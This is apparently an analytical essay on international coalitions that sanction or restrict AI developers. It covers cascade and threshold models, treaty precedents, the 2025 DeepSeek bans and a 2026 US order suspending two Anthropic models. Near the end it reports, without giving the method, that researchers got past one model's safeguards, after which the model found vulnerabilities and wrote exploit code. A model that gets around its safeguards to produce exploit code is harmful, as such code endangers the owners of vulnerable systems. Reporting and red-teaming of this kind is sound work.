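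Early investors gain little by leaving once the risk of sanctions rises. A cloud company can end a lease at that point, but MiraclePlus could not undo the support it had already given. An incubator has to judge the risk when it first invests, often in a company a few months old whose technology it cannot fully trace. If it backs 50 startups and thinks each has a 1 percent chance of bringing sanctions on the incubator, the chance that at least one does is about 39 percent. It could respond by checking founders' backgrounds more carefully, which would discourage the use of stolen technology, or by avoiding founders who have worked at American AI companies, which would also punish people who have stolen nothing.

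## How one government's sanction draws in others

In the opening example, countries C and D copied B's ban on Norvane, while country E kept buying. If the bans push Norvane to fix its model, E's hospitals become safer too, even though its businesses never had to go without the product. Economists call this free riding, and it is the usual obstacle to agreements that require each member to give something up for a benefit everyone shares. Exclusion spreads only if governments have reasons to join that outweigh the incentive to free ride.

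### Why governments follow one another

One government's ban can give another government evidence that a product is dangerous. Suppose C's regulators put the chance that Norvane's model is dangerous at 30 percent and would ban it if the chance were above 50 percent. They think B's regulators would ban a dangerous model 80 percent of the time and a safe one 20 percent of the time. Once B bans the model, C's estimate should rise to about 63 percent, so C bans it too. But D learns nothing from C's ban if it already knows about B's and knows that C simply followed B. Several bans may then depend on one investigation, and they all lose their justification if that investigation was wrong.

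A country also loses less by joining the sanctions when others have already joined. One that acts alone puts its own businesses at a disadvantage against foreign rivals that still use the model, and it bears all of the home state's retaliation. As others join, fewer rivals keep that advantage, and the home state has to divide its retaliation among more countries or spend more on it.

Governments that have imposed sanctions can press others to join. After the United States restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, it spent months persuading Japan and the Netherlands, which have their own equipment makers, to do the same. Both introduced controls in 2023.

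Sometimes one government's sanction changes the facts on which another government bases its policy. In January 2020 Britain decided to let Huawei supply up to 35 percent of the less sensitive parts of its 5G phone networks. In May the United States moved to cut Huawei off from chips made with American technology. British security officials concluded that they could no longer vouch for Huawei equipment built with unfamiliar replacement chips, and in July the government told phone companies to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment and to remove what they had by the end of 2027. American officials had also been lobbying Britain, but Britain's stated reason makes this an unusually clear case of one sanction causing another.

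Finally, a government may join because it fears being shut out. If members restrict trade with countries that stay outside, those countries lose more trade with each new member.

### A threshold model

Most of these reasons become stronger as the coalition grows. Suppose a government gains b from joining and would bear a cost K if it joined alone, and each percentage point of coalition weight improves the balance by g. If W is the coalition's weight, the government joins when

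b + g × W ≥ K, which is the same as W ≥ (K − b) / g.

With b at 5, K at 6 and g at 0.1, a jurisdiction joins once the coalition's weight reaches 10, which is its threshold. The table shows six jurisdictions with different thresholds, each weighted by its share of world spending on AI services.

| Jurisdiction | Weight (%) | Threshold (%) | Coalition's weight after it joins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
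| P | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Q | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| R | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| S | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| T | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| U | 30 | 70 | 100 |

P is willing to ban the firm alone, so it acts first. Its ban brings the coalition to Q's threshold, Q's ban brings it to R's, and so on until all six governments have joined.

Now suppose the firm's home state threatens Q with a little more retaliation, which raises Q's cost from 6 to 6.2 and its threshold from 10 to 12. P still joins, but no other government follows. The coalition holds 10 percent of the market instead of all of it, although five of the six governments have the same preferences as before. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described this effect in 1978 with an imaginary crowd, in which a slight change in one person's willingness to riot decided whether a hundred people rioted or only one. Someone who saw P acting alone might wrongly conclude that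 no other government was close to joining.

P and R can get past the obstacle by starting together. Their combined 25 percent is above Q's threshold, so Q joins and brings the total to 35, and S, T and U follow as before. R takes a risk by starting early, because it wants 20 percent alongside it and has only P's 10 until Q joins and adds another 10.

Applying the threshold model to governments that might ban a single firm extends it beyond its original use. Because nobody can observe these governments' thresholds in advance, it is easy to fit the model to any outcome afterwards. The model is more useful for showing why a coalition may depend on one hesitant member, and why governments might want to commit jointly, than for making predictions.

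### Minimum participation and the Montreal Protocol

A treaty can remove R's risk with a minimum-participation clause, which delays the treaty's obligations until enough countries have ratified it. If the treaty took effect at 35 percent, P, Q and R could all sign safely, because none would have to act until enough others had joined to satisfy it. A 90 percent threshold would be too high, because any one of R, S, T and U could block the treaty by refusing to sign.

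The Montreal Protocol of 1987 had such a clause. Its members agreed to cut their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. The treaty could take effect in 1989 only if at least eleven members, together accounting for at least two-thirds of world consumption, ratified it. It also banned trade in CFCs between members and non-members.

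Scott Barrett, an economist at Columbia University, has long studied why this treaty worked when many others did not. In *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (2019), he and Dannenberg explain that the trade ban created a tipping point, a level of membership above which every remaining country does better by joining. The minimum-participation clause helped the treaty reach it. They cite a 2015 study by Wagner, which found that, because of the trade ban, early adoption by some countries caused others to adopt. This is evidence of a cascade, rather than of many governments reacting separately to the same science.

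Some countries needed more than the threat of lost trade. India was planning to expand its production of CFCs and at first refused to join the Montreal Protocol, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. Wealthy members then agreed to help poorer ones pay for the change and to share the technology with them, and India joined in 1992. By 2000, 170 states were members, according to DeSombre's *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (2000).

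DeSombre calls that experience "remarkably particular" in a subtitle, and *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* lists reasons why. Scientists agreed about the cause, the public could easily understand the risk of skin cancer, and industry had reasonable substitutes for CFCs. Most countries also expected the benefits to exceed the costs, so some influential states would have acted alone. A ban on one AI developer may resemble the CFC case if its rivals sell similar models, but a ban on building more capable AI does not, because nothing else could do what such systems might do.

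Barrett and Dannenberg also built a general model of agreements that use tariffs to punish free riders. The following numbers are invented to show how it works. Each of eleven identical countries saves 3 by free riding. A non-member loses 0.5 for each member that taxes its goods, and a member earns 0.1 for each non-member it taxes. No country wants to join first, because it would earn only 1 from taxing the other ten. Once ten countries have joined, the last one has reason to follow, because it would lose 5 by staying out. The tipping point is five other members, when a country that joins avoids 2.5 in tariffs and earns 0.5 by taxing the five still outside, which exactly offsets the 3 it gives up.

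Retaliation makes the tipping point much higher. Suppose non-members respond with their own tariffs, and each pair of tariffs costs both countries 0.4. A country that joins then saves 0.4 for every member and loses 0.4 for every non-member, so it gains by joining only when nine of the other ten have already joined. Barrett and Dannenberg find that retaliation makes it more likely that no country will join. They warn that countries may fail to reach universal membership even when it would be stable.

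They then tested participation rules in a laboratory. In some groups, a single player could make everyone's trade depend on contributing to the public good, a benefit that everyone shares whether or not they contribute. In other groups, this trade link took effect only if enough players voted for it to pass the tipping point. The groups that voted used the link less often, but they were more likely to cooperate successfully and did better overall. A government that wants a cascade against an AI firm may therefore do better to line up partners first than to act alone and hope that others follow.

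### Climate clubs

In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) estimated how large a trade penalty it would take to stop countries from free riding on climate policy. In his proposed club, every member charges at least an agreed price for carbon emissions and puts the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. He divided the world into 15 regions and calculated which would join under 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff.

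Without a tariff, no region joined at any price. At carbon prices of $12.50 and $25 a ton, a tariff of about 2 percent was enough for full participation. At $50, a tariff of 5 percent achieved more than 90 percent of the possible gains. But at $100, even a 10 percent tariff did not persuade every region to join, because cutting emissions cost so much that most preferred to pay the tariffs. With so few members, the tariffs also applied to less of the non-members' trade, which weakened the penalty.

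Nordhaus's example of the United States shows why small tariffs can be effective. Suppose all other high-income countries have joined a club with a carbon price of $25. Without tariffs, joining would leave the United States $8.2 billion a year worse off. With a 4 percent tariff, it would lose $15.6 billion in trade by staying out and gain $36.7 billion by joining and taxing the remaining non-members. Joining would then leave it $44.1 billion better off than staying out.

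Most of that advantage comes from being able to impose a tariff. If the United States gained nothing from taxing non-members, joining would still leave it $7.4 billion better off than staying out, but modest retaliation could cancel that gain. Nordhaus's penalty is unusual because it benefits the countries that impose it, whereas he notes that most sanctions also hurt them. A ban on an AI developer normally hurts the members because their own businesses lose a product they wanted.

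Nordhaus assumes that non-members do not retaliate, and he proposes changing international trade law to forbid retaliation. Barrett and Dannenberg think a promise not to retaliate would not be credible. Barrett (2008) warned in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that strong trade restrictions might be neither credible nor legitimate. Barrett (2016) wrote that the international system is very bad at enforcement and very good at coordination, which suggests designing agreements that countries want to join once enough others have.

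A club may also work without holding every country to the same terms. In Iverson's (2024) model, a second tier of countries must match a fixed fraction of the first tier's average carbon price or face tariffs. The stable first tier contains only the United States and the European Union, yet the club cuts emissions four and a half times as much as countries would without coordination, though this is only a third of the efficient level.

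By extension, a government gives up little by joining a ban on one developer that has good competitors, so mild pressure might persuade many governments to join, as with a low carbon price. Giving up the most advanced AI altogether is a much larger sacrifice, more like the $100 carbon price.

### The proposal for middle powers

In 2025 Conjecture, an AI safety company, and ControlAI, a campaign group, proposed that middle powers use trade to prevent the development of artificial superintelligence. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at essentially every mental task. Middle powers are countries such as Britain, Japan or Brazil that have some influence but cannot compete with the United States or China in building superintelligence.

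The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of both world GDP and world population. Members would restrict imports of AI services from non-members and exports of AI hardware and software to them. If a country or other actor outside the agreement pursued increasingly dangerous research, members would jointly move from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases they could claim a right to self-defence.

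The import limits would depend on where a developer was based, so an American company could change its conduct and still lose the coalition's markets unless the United States joined or the company moved.

The argument rests on the claim that a race to superintelligence has no good outcome for middle powers. Either everyone loses control of the technology, or one superpower becomes overwhelmingly dominant and other countries have to hope it respects their independence. A middle power could reject this claim and try to benefit from the race. Forethought, a research organisation, proposes that countries such as Britain, Japan and South Korea help the United States compete with China and bargain over what they receive in return. A government that finds this bargain credible has much less reason to join the sanctions.

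The proposal also needs enough middle powers to start without a superpower. The GDP requirement looks achievable. *After the Rupture* (Rasmussen 2026), by a former NATO secretary general, proposes an alliance of democracies with around 30 percent of world GDP, although for other purposes. The population requirement is harder. The EU, Japan, Britain, Canada and South Korea produce more than a quarter of world GDP but have only about 9 percent of the world's people. Adding Indonesia, Brazil, Nigeria and Mexico would still leave them slightly short. India could fill the gap by itself, so it would have considerable bargaining power over the terms.

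Conjecture and ControlAI think that a coalition with 20 percent of world GDP could put meaningful pressure on a superpower, but its import limits alone probably could not. Countries other than the United States and China produce about 57 percent of world GDP. If Anthropic's foreign sales were spread across those countries in proportion to GDP, the coalition would buy about 35 percent of them. At the company's 2025 regional shares, that would be around 12 percent of total revenue, just below the 13.3 percent at which the firm in the earlier example gave in to a modest demand. Giving up more capable models would cost a developer far more than meeting that demand.

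Export controls could do more damage if the members included the Netherlands, South Korea or Taiwan, which the chip industry depends on. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, the policy writer Leicht agrees that such countries have leverage but thinks using it would be economically suicidal.

According to the argument, a cascade should follow. As the coalition grows, joining should become more attractive and staying out more expensive, until one superpower joins and the other faces isolation. The minimum-participation rule would help the coalition start but would not guarantee that others joined. In the threshold model, a coalition that reaches 35 percent stalls there if S will join only at 40 percent. Stalling is more likely if members face retaliation, and a coalition confronting the United States or China should expect a lot of retaliation.

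The United States could also try to pressure members into leaving one at a time. Conjecture and ControlAI want members to share the cost of retaliation, but a superpower can choose whom to threaten. Clayton and colleagues estimate that losing American supplies alone would cost Mexico about ten times the share of profits it would cost India. One departure could lead to others. Suppose P, Q, R, S and T have joined, Q's threshold is still 12, and the United States persuades R to leave. T then has only 35 percent alongside it, below its threshold of 50, so it leaves. S has only 20 and leaves too. Q is left with only P's 10, so it also leaves, and the coalition has shrunk from 70 percent to 10.

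One of the proposal's co-authors called this a good point and said the first version had not dealt with it. He suggested very heavy penalties for leaving. These would keep a country in the coalition even after its weight fell below the level at which it would have joined, but would also make governments more reluctant to sign. He added that a government would be hard to tempt away if it believed that even a successful American superintelligence would end its independence. This reply depends on governments holding that belief firmly. Leicht, who describes the plan as an all-in strategy with "no off-ramps", doubts that they would, since members would be politically diverse and could gain a great deal by defecting.

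Finally, the coalition has to succeed before a superpower thinks superintelligence is within reach. Critics object that American or Chinese leaders who expected it in two to five years would accept enormous economic costs for a chance at a decisive advantage. Suppose, for illustration, that isolation would cost a superpower 5 percent of its national income a year for three years, and its leaders value victory at ten years' income. They would accept isolation if racing raised their chance of victory by more than 1.5 percentage points.

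The co-author found this objection reasonable and said it was why the proposal included the right to self-defence. He thought harsh economic measures could still slow the superpowers' programmes and give middle powers time to prepare a military deterrent. The coalition would then no longer be relying on market exclusion. Its claim to self-defence would also be weak, because the UN Charter recognises that right after an armed attack, and few governments would accept that AI research is an armed attack.

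The leaders' view of the danger could matter more than the sanctions. Suppose they think racing raises their chance of victory by 20 percentage points, which is worth two years' income to them, but also raises the chance of losing control of the technology by 5 points. If they value that loss of control at fifty years' income, the expected loss from racing is 2.5 years' income, which exceeds the gain, so they would stop even without sanctions. If they put the added risk at 1 point, they would race despite the sanctions. Sanctions that cost 0.15 years' income would change the decision only if the expected gain and loss were already nearly equal.

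Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use game theory to reach a similar conclusion in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*. They find that each superpower's best choice is to halt once it considers losing control of AI bad enough, and they present evidence that concern about this risk is growing worldwide. Katzke and Futerman (2024) describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer mutual restraint but fears that the other will not keep to it. If they are right, a coalition might achieve more by helping the superpowers verify each other's restraint than by threatening their trade.

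However, waiting for leaders to become more worried is risky. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) warns that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI as chips spread and developers need less computing power to reach the same capability. He cites estimates that the computing power needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

### Starting with the United States and China

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, proposes starting with a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the computing used to train AI models. Under its draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, monitor those above 10²², and keep large groups of AI chips in facilities open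 to inspection.

Scher and colleagues start with the United States and China because a halt by only one would not last. They estimate that an American pause might gain around six months before the closest Chinese company caught up. They expect that if both countries stopped, their influence would lead nearly all other states to follow, and that economic sanctions would be available against those that did not.

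In the threshold model, this is like asking T and U to start together. Their combined weight of 50 percent would meet the thresholds of P, Q, R and S at once, and once those four joined, the thresholds of T and U would be met too. The coalition would form quickly, leaving little time for anyone to draw members away. But T and U have the highest thresholds, so they are the hardest to persuade to go first. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

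Both proposals treat countries that stay out similarly. MIRI suggests banning imports of these countries' AI services, partly because their developers could undercut competitors that pay for safety and monitoring. Non-members would also lose access to advanced chips and the machines for making them, while members could use the coalition's computing for beneficial purposes. MIRI expects small states to hesitate at first because monitoring non-members costs them a lot relative to their economies. It proposes that the United States, China and other large economies do most of that work early, much as wealthy countries helped pay for the Montreal Protocol.

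MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to wartime alliances between rivals. It argues that some powerful actors will want superintelligence too much for threats to deter them, so members would have to make it impossible to build. The draft agreement would allow members to move from sanctions to cyberattacks and to seizing or disabling hardware. Cutting off a developer's chips fits the aim of preventing development better than closing its markets, because it limits what the developer can do even if the developer never changes its mind.

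A coalition led by superpowers would still have trouble disciplining its leaders. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers an agreement between China and the NATO countries in which members cannot shut down one another's AI development. He concludes that the great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. He recommends letting members withdraw on four months' notice so that they could respond if an outsider began to catch up. Four months is roughly the shortest time anyone has taken to complete a leading AI data centre. A withdrawal clause makes joining less risky, but fear of one outsider could then break up the coalition.

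### The restrictions on DeepSeek in 2025

Governments in several countries restricted DeepSeek soon after it released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. The model performed nearly as well as leading American ones, and the company's free app quickly topped download charts. The table lists some of the main measures outside the United States.

| Date in 2025 | Jurisdiction | Measure | Main stated concern |
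|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January | Italy | Order to stop processing the data of people in Italy | Privacy |
| 31 January | Taiwan | Ban for public bodies and critical infrastructure | Data reaching China |
| 4 February | Australia | Removal from federal government systems and devices | National security |
| 5–6 February | South Korea | Blocks on computers at several ministries | Leaks of official data |
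| 15 February | South Korea | Suspension of new app downloads | Privacy |
| 27 June | Germany (Berlin) | Request that Apple and Google remove the app | Transfers of data to China |
| 9 July | Czech Republic | Ban for public administration | National security |

Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea all acted within 17 days, which looks like a cascade, and each later government could point to those before it. But the governments were also reacting to the same facts. DeepSeek stated in its privacy policy that it stored users' data in China, where the law can require companies to help the intelligence services. On 29 January, security researchers reported that the company had left a database containing chat records open to anyone on the internet.

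Taiwan and Australia would probably have acted even if Italy had not. Taiwan had restricted Chinese technology in government since 2019, and Australia had banned TikTok from official devices in 2023. Applying the same policy to another Chinese app was easy and took only days. In the model's terms, their thresholds were at or near zero, so they probably would not count as part of a cascade that Italy started.

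Europe offers a better comparison because the same privacy law applies throughout the EU, so regulators persuaded by Italy's order could have issued similar ones within weeks. Authorities in Ireland, France and Belgium mostly asked questions or opened inquiries instead. Berlin's commissioner acted five months later, based on her own finding that DeepSeek had not shown it protected German users' data in China. She had asked the company to fix the problem or withdraw before she turned to the app stores. Italy's order may have drawn attention to DeepSeek, but it did not set off a series of bans.

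South Korea's decisions also seem to have depended on what DeepSeek did. The privacy regulator suspended downloads while the company corrected its handling of personal data, and the app returned on 28 April after DeepSeek changed its policies. The regulator lifted the suspension while other governments kept their restrictions. Those governments did not then relax theirs, as they might have if each had been restricting DeepSeek because the others were.

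The timing fits governments reacting separately to R1's release better than it fits a self-sustaining cascade. Most of the measures came soon after the release, followed by occasional additions such as the Czech ban and the US order for civilian agencies in 2026. In a cascade, each new ban should have made it easier for other governments to join, so the pace should not have dropped. Governments probably still influenced each other somewhat, since an official in Seoul or Prague could defend a ban more easily when Australia and Taiwan already had one, but the dates don't show how much this mattered.

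Most of these measures also required little sacrifice from the governments. They kept DeepSeek off official devices to protect state data but left private users free to use it. Only Italy and South Korea restricted the app for the general public, and together they produce less than 4 percent of world GDP. None of the governments penalised countries that kept using DeepSeek, so the restrictions did not test whether fear of being shut out of trade, which helped the Montreal Protocol spread, would lead countries to join sanctions against an AI company.

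## How much the size of the coalition matters

A cascade that stops at a quarter of the market may be more than enough to change a firm's conduct or far too small, depending on whether the members close their markets to the firm or withhold supplies from it.

### Markets and supplies side by side

The firm in the earlier examples has revenue of 100, a contribution margin of 60 percent and fixed costs of 45, so it makes a profit of 15. It spends 50 on computing, and the elasticity of substitution between its suppliers is 6. A coalition demands a change that would cost the firm 8. The table shows what the firm loses by refusing. The coalition's weight is its share of the firm's revenue when it closes markets, and its share of the firm's computing supply when it withholds computing.

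| Coalition weight | Loss from closed markets | Profit left | Loss from withheld computing | Profit left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 9 | 1.1 | 13.9 |
| 25% | 15 | 0 | 3.0 | 12.0 |
| 50% | 30 | −15 | 7.4 | 7.6 |
| 85% | 51 | −36 | 23.1 | −8.1 |
| 95% | 57 | −42 | 41.0 | −26.0 |

Complying would leave the firm a profit of 7 whatever the coalition's weight. As before, the firm complies if the closed markets supply more than 13.3 percent of its revenue, and refusing would eliminate its profit at 25 percent. A coalition that withholds computing must control 52 percent of the firm's supply before the firm prefers to comply, and 73 percent before refusing would eliminate its profit.

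In this example, closing markets does more damage than withholding the same share of supply until the coalition controls about 98 percent. But once the coalition controls about 78 percent, losing one more point of supply hurts the firm more than losing one more point of revenue. Suppose a country with a weight of 5 percent joins. If it closes its market, the firm loses another 3, however many countries joined earlier. If it withholds computing, the firm loses another 0.6 when the coalition already had 10 percent, 1.2 when it had 50 percent and nearly 12 when it had 90 percent.

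A coalition that closes markets can therefore start small and add members as they become willing. One that withholds supplies should find out early whether the last few suppliers will join, because without them the first members give up sales for little effect. The last suppliers can also demand large concessions for joining, since they know the coalition needs them.

Clayton and colleagues find the same pattern in finance. The American coalition in their data leaves out Singapore and offshore centres such as Bermuda, and they expect that recruiting Singapore would add considerably to American power. In their formula, the effect of each member also depends on when it joins. Suppose the United States supplies 22 percent of a country's foreign financial services and its allies supply another 56 percent. With their elasticity of 1.78, losing only the American services multiplies the cost of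 the country's basket of foreign financial services by 1.4, losing only the allies' services multiplies it by 2.9, and losing both multiplies it by 7. The United States therefore adds 0.4 to the multiplier if it acts alone and 4.1 if it joins after its allies.

In a simplified version of their model, bringing another dollar of a buyer's spending under the coalition's control adds power in proportion to 1 / ((σ − 1)(1 − w)), where σ is the input's elasticity and w is the share of that input the coalition already controls. Suppose the coalition controls 90 percent of foreign finance, with an elasticity of 1.78, and 50 percent of foreign goods, with an elasticity of 6. Another dollar of finance then adds as much power as 32 dollars of goods, so a small financial centre could add more to such a coalition's power than a large manufacturing country.

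### Which assumptions matter most

The next table changes one assumption at a time. It gives the coalition weight above which the firm complies and the weight above which refusing would leave it with a loss.

| Assumption changed | Closed markets: firm complies | Closed markets: profit gone | Withheld computing: firm complies | Withheld computing: profit gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 25% | 52% | 73% |
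| Margin of 50% | 16% | 10% | 52% | 38% |
| Margin of 80% | 10% | 44% | 52% | 93% |
| Fixed costs of 20 | 13% | 67% | 52% | 95% |
| Fixed costs of 55 | 13% | 8% | 52% | 38% |
| Elasticity of 10 | 13% | 25% | 74% | 91% |
| Elasticity of 3 | 13% | 25% | 26% | 41% |
| Elasticity of 1.78 | 13% | 25% | 11% | 19% |

The results depend most on the elasticity, which measures how easily the developer can replace withheld supplies. When it falls from 10 to 1.78, the share of computing that a coalition needs to win its demand falls from 74 to 11 percent. Raising the margin from 50 to 80 percent lowers the share of revenue the coalition needs only from 16 to 10 percent. Fixed costs again affect only when the developer starts losing money. A government that wants to change a developer's conduct by withholding supplies should therefore study how easily the developer can replace them. If it wants to drive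 the developer out of business, it also needs to know the developer's fixed costs and how long investors would cover its losses.

The elasticity also determines whether withholding supplies or closing markets works at a lower coalition weight. At about 2, the coalition needs the same share of supplies as of revenue. Below that, withholding supplies works at the lower weight. As the elasticity falls towards 1, each supplier becomes harder to do without. In Clayton and colleagues' model, when the elasticity is exactly 1, the buyer can produce nothing unless it has every supplier, so a country that controls any one of them has as much power as a country that controls them all.

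Nobody has measured this number for an AI developer's computing, and it probably changes with time. A developer that loses its chips in the middle of a training run cannot replace them within a week at any reasonable price. With two years to rewrite software and sign new contracts, it may replace most of them. A coalition that looks weak over the long run could still win a quick concession if the firm believes the cutoff will last.

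A larger demand requires a larger coalition. If complying costs 16 instead of 8, the coalition must account for 26.7 percent of the firm's revenue or 75 percent of its computing. A coalition that is too small for its demand can ask for less, which may be easier than finding another member.

### Whether larger coalitions succeed more often

These calculations assume that the coalition holds together and that the firm weighs costs correctly. The evidence on whether larger coalitions win more concessions comes from sanctions against countries, so applying it to a developer is again an extrapolation.

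Drezner (2000), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*, found that earlier statistical tests had shown either no link between international cooperation and the success of sanctions or a negative one. He studied 110 cases from a data set covering 1914 to 1990. The leading country had no cooperation from others in 61 cases and significant cooperation in only 10. Targets made fewer concessions as cooperation increased, unless an international organisation supported the sanctions. This was true even though partners added economic weight. The sanctioning countries accounted for 18 percent of the target's trade when one acted alone and 56 percent when cooperation was highest.

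Drezner's explanation is that loose coalitions tend to fall apart, so a target has reason to wait. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the United States restricted grain sales to it, and Canada, Australia, Argentina and the European Community promised not to take advantage of the restrictions. Within days, the Soviet Union offered Argentina 25 percent more than the market price, and Argentina dropped out. Australia and then Canada increased their sales. The Soviet Union imported a record 31 million tons of grain in 1980, and President Reagan ended the embargo the next year.

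The political scientist Lisa Martin studied how such coalitions grow in her 1992 book *Coercive Cooperation*. She found that a government has more reason to join sanctions as others do, and that the leading country has to commit a lot of money and diplomatic effort to win their support. Drezner adds that members also have less reason to stay as others leave. An organisation can slow these departures by compensating members that are tempted to leave, reassuring each that the others are staying, and giving leaders an excuse to resist pressure at home.

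Large coalitions could still be useful despite his results. He holds the target's economic losses constant, so he compares lone countries with coalitions that did the same damage. But losses rose with cooperation, so this comparison leaves out a coalition's main advantage, which is that it can do more damage. He also has little evidence on organisations, which supported the sanctions in only 24 cases. He estimates that a coalition with an organisation's support did better than a lone country only at the higher levels of cooperation.

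Other researchers looked for reasons adding members might backfire. In a 1999 article, the economists William Kaempfer and Anton Lowenberg considered politics inside the target country. Sanctions make goods scarce, so people who can still get them profit. If those people support the regime, harsher sanctions by a larger coalition can strengthen it. This argument fits a company poorly because the resellers who may profit from a ban on an AI model don't keep the developer's managers in office.

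Miers and Morgan (2002), in *Multilateral Sanctions and Foreign Policy Success*, offer an explanation that fits a developer better. They use models in which governments disagree over several issues at once. Suppose one government wants a developer to accept audits, a second wants it to delete personal data and a third wants it to pay publishers. The developer can satisfy the first two and leave the third to continue its sanctions alone. If all three make the same demand, it has less opportunity to divide them. DeepSeek's case was similar in one respect. The company regained its place in South Korea's app stores by improving its privacy practices, which did not address Australia's security concerns.

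The basic finding changed when researchers collected more cases. In *Multilateral Versus Unilateral Sanctions Reconsidered*, Bapat and Morgan (2009) used the Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES) data, which also include sanctions that were threatened but never imposed, and found that multilateral sanctions succeeded more often than unilateral ones. The advantage depended on how many issues were in dispute and whether an international institution took part.

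The apparent effect of coalition size may also depend on how researchers analyse the data. In *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness*, Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues (2013) tested 18 possible influences on success in 842 TIES cases from 1971 to 2000. They ran a regression for every combination of the 18, more than 262,000 in all. Severe costs to the target and the involvement of an international institution were consistently associated with success, but having more than one sanctioning country had no systematic effect. Controlling for the target's costs cannot fully explain this last result, because about half of the regressions left those costs out.

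A large coalition can impose severe costs and work through an institution, but it may do neither. The seven or so governments that restricted DeepSeek in 2025 mostly protected their own devices, and they did not act through an institution. By the standards of these studies, the number of governments would be a poor measure of the pressure on the company.

Difficult cases may attract large coalitions, which is a problem for all of this research. Suppose a coalition always raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points, from 60 to 80 percent against a pliable target and from 20 to 40 percent against a stubborn one. Governments build coalitions against 20 of 100 pliable targets and 80 of 100 stubborn ones, and lone countries act against the rest. The coalitions then succeed 48 percent of the time and the lone countries 52 percent, so coalitions look slightly worse even though they raised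 the chance of success against every target they faced.

Drezner looked for this pattern and did not find it. Cooperation was no more common in territorial disputes or between hostile countries, where he expected targets to be most stubborn. But these are only rough proxies for stubbornness, which nobody can observe directly.

Lists of imposed sanctions may also over-represent stubborn targets, because a target that expects to give in may do so when threatened, before the sanctions start. Bapat and colleagues therefore analysed 664 threats separately, and found that costs and institutions mattered at that stage too. A list of bans on AI companies would have the same problem, because it would omit a developer that changed its product after a private warning.

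### What partners added against Iran and Russia

It is easier to estimate how much damage a coalition does than how much it changes the target's mind. *Brothers in Arms* (Chowdhry, Hinz and colleagues, 2023) simulates the effects of the sanctions on Iran in 2012 and Russia in 2014. It first estimates how much the sanctions raised the cost of trade in each sector, then puts those increases into a model of the world economy and varies which countries take part and how severe the measures are. The table shows the target's loss of welfare, which is roughly its loss of real income.

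| Coalition and measures | Iran's loss | Russia's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Actual coalition, actual measures | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| Actual coalition and China, actual measures | 3.3% | 1.8% |
| Whole world, actual measures | 4.9% | 2.5% |
| Actual coalition, full embargo | 4.0% | 8.8% |
| Whole world, full embargo | 13.2% | 15.2% |

Iran's losses would have grown more if every other country had joined the sanctions than if the existing members had imposed a full embargo. For Russia, a full embargo by the existing members would have increased losses far more than adding countries. The sanctions on Iran already included an oil embargo and exclusion from the SWIFT banking network, so the members had less left to cut off, whereas the sanctions on Russia spared most of its oil and gas. Whether a coalition should add members or tighten its sanctions therefore depends on how much trade its members still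 allow.

On average, a country did 20.2 percent more damage to Iran when it joined the coalition last than it would have alone, and 12 percent more to Russia. These gains are small compared with the steep rise in the computing example. Most of the measures raised the cost of trading many goods, and the targets could still replace much of what they lost.

Some countries mattered far more than others. The EU countries together could have caused 44 percent of the coalition's damage to Iran and 78 percent of its damage to Russia. China, which did not join, would have increased Iran's loss by 75 percent and Russia's by 22 percent, while losing about 0.03 percent of its own welfare or less. India, the next most valuable recruit against Iran, would have added only a quarter as much as China.

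Chowdhry and colleagues also built hypothetical coalitions by repeatedly adding the country that did the most damage for each dollar of its own losses, until the coalition matched the damage done by the actual one. They needed only 10 countries against Iran, including China and Russia, compared with 36 in the actual coalition. They needed 43 against Russia, compared with 37, so choosing members by efficiency did not always make the coalition smaller.

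These simulations assume that no existing member leaves or relaxes its measures when China joins, and they measure harm rather than concessions. But they show how misleading a count of members can be, even for a country that trades with most of the world. A developer may depend on three cloud companies and one chip designer, so who the members are could matter even more.

### One government and two models

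The June 2026 order that barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models shows how much one well-placed government can do. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to selected cyberdefence partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one.

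The US government asked for changes before it used its legal powers. IAPP reports that a senior official told Politico export controls were a last resort after hours of "begging" the company to cooperate. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the 12 June order as the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

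Anthropic disagreed with the decision but obeyed it at once. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that the reported method was narrow and that other public models could find the same flaws. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

Market size cannot explain this result. If every foreign government had banned the two models, Anthropic could have kept selling them in the United States, its largest market. A company can leave a foreign market much more easily than the state where it has its headquarters, most of its managers and much of its property.

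The immediate loss of sales was probably small, because the models had been on sale for only three days and Anthropic's older models stayed available. A lasting ban would have been much worse, because Anthropic earns most of its revenue from models less than six months old. Anthropic was also preparing to list its shares. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that open hostility with the administration could have obstructed the listing, as could investors' fear that the government might switch off Anthropic's models again.

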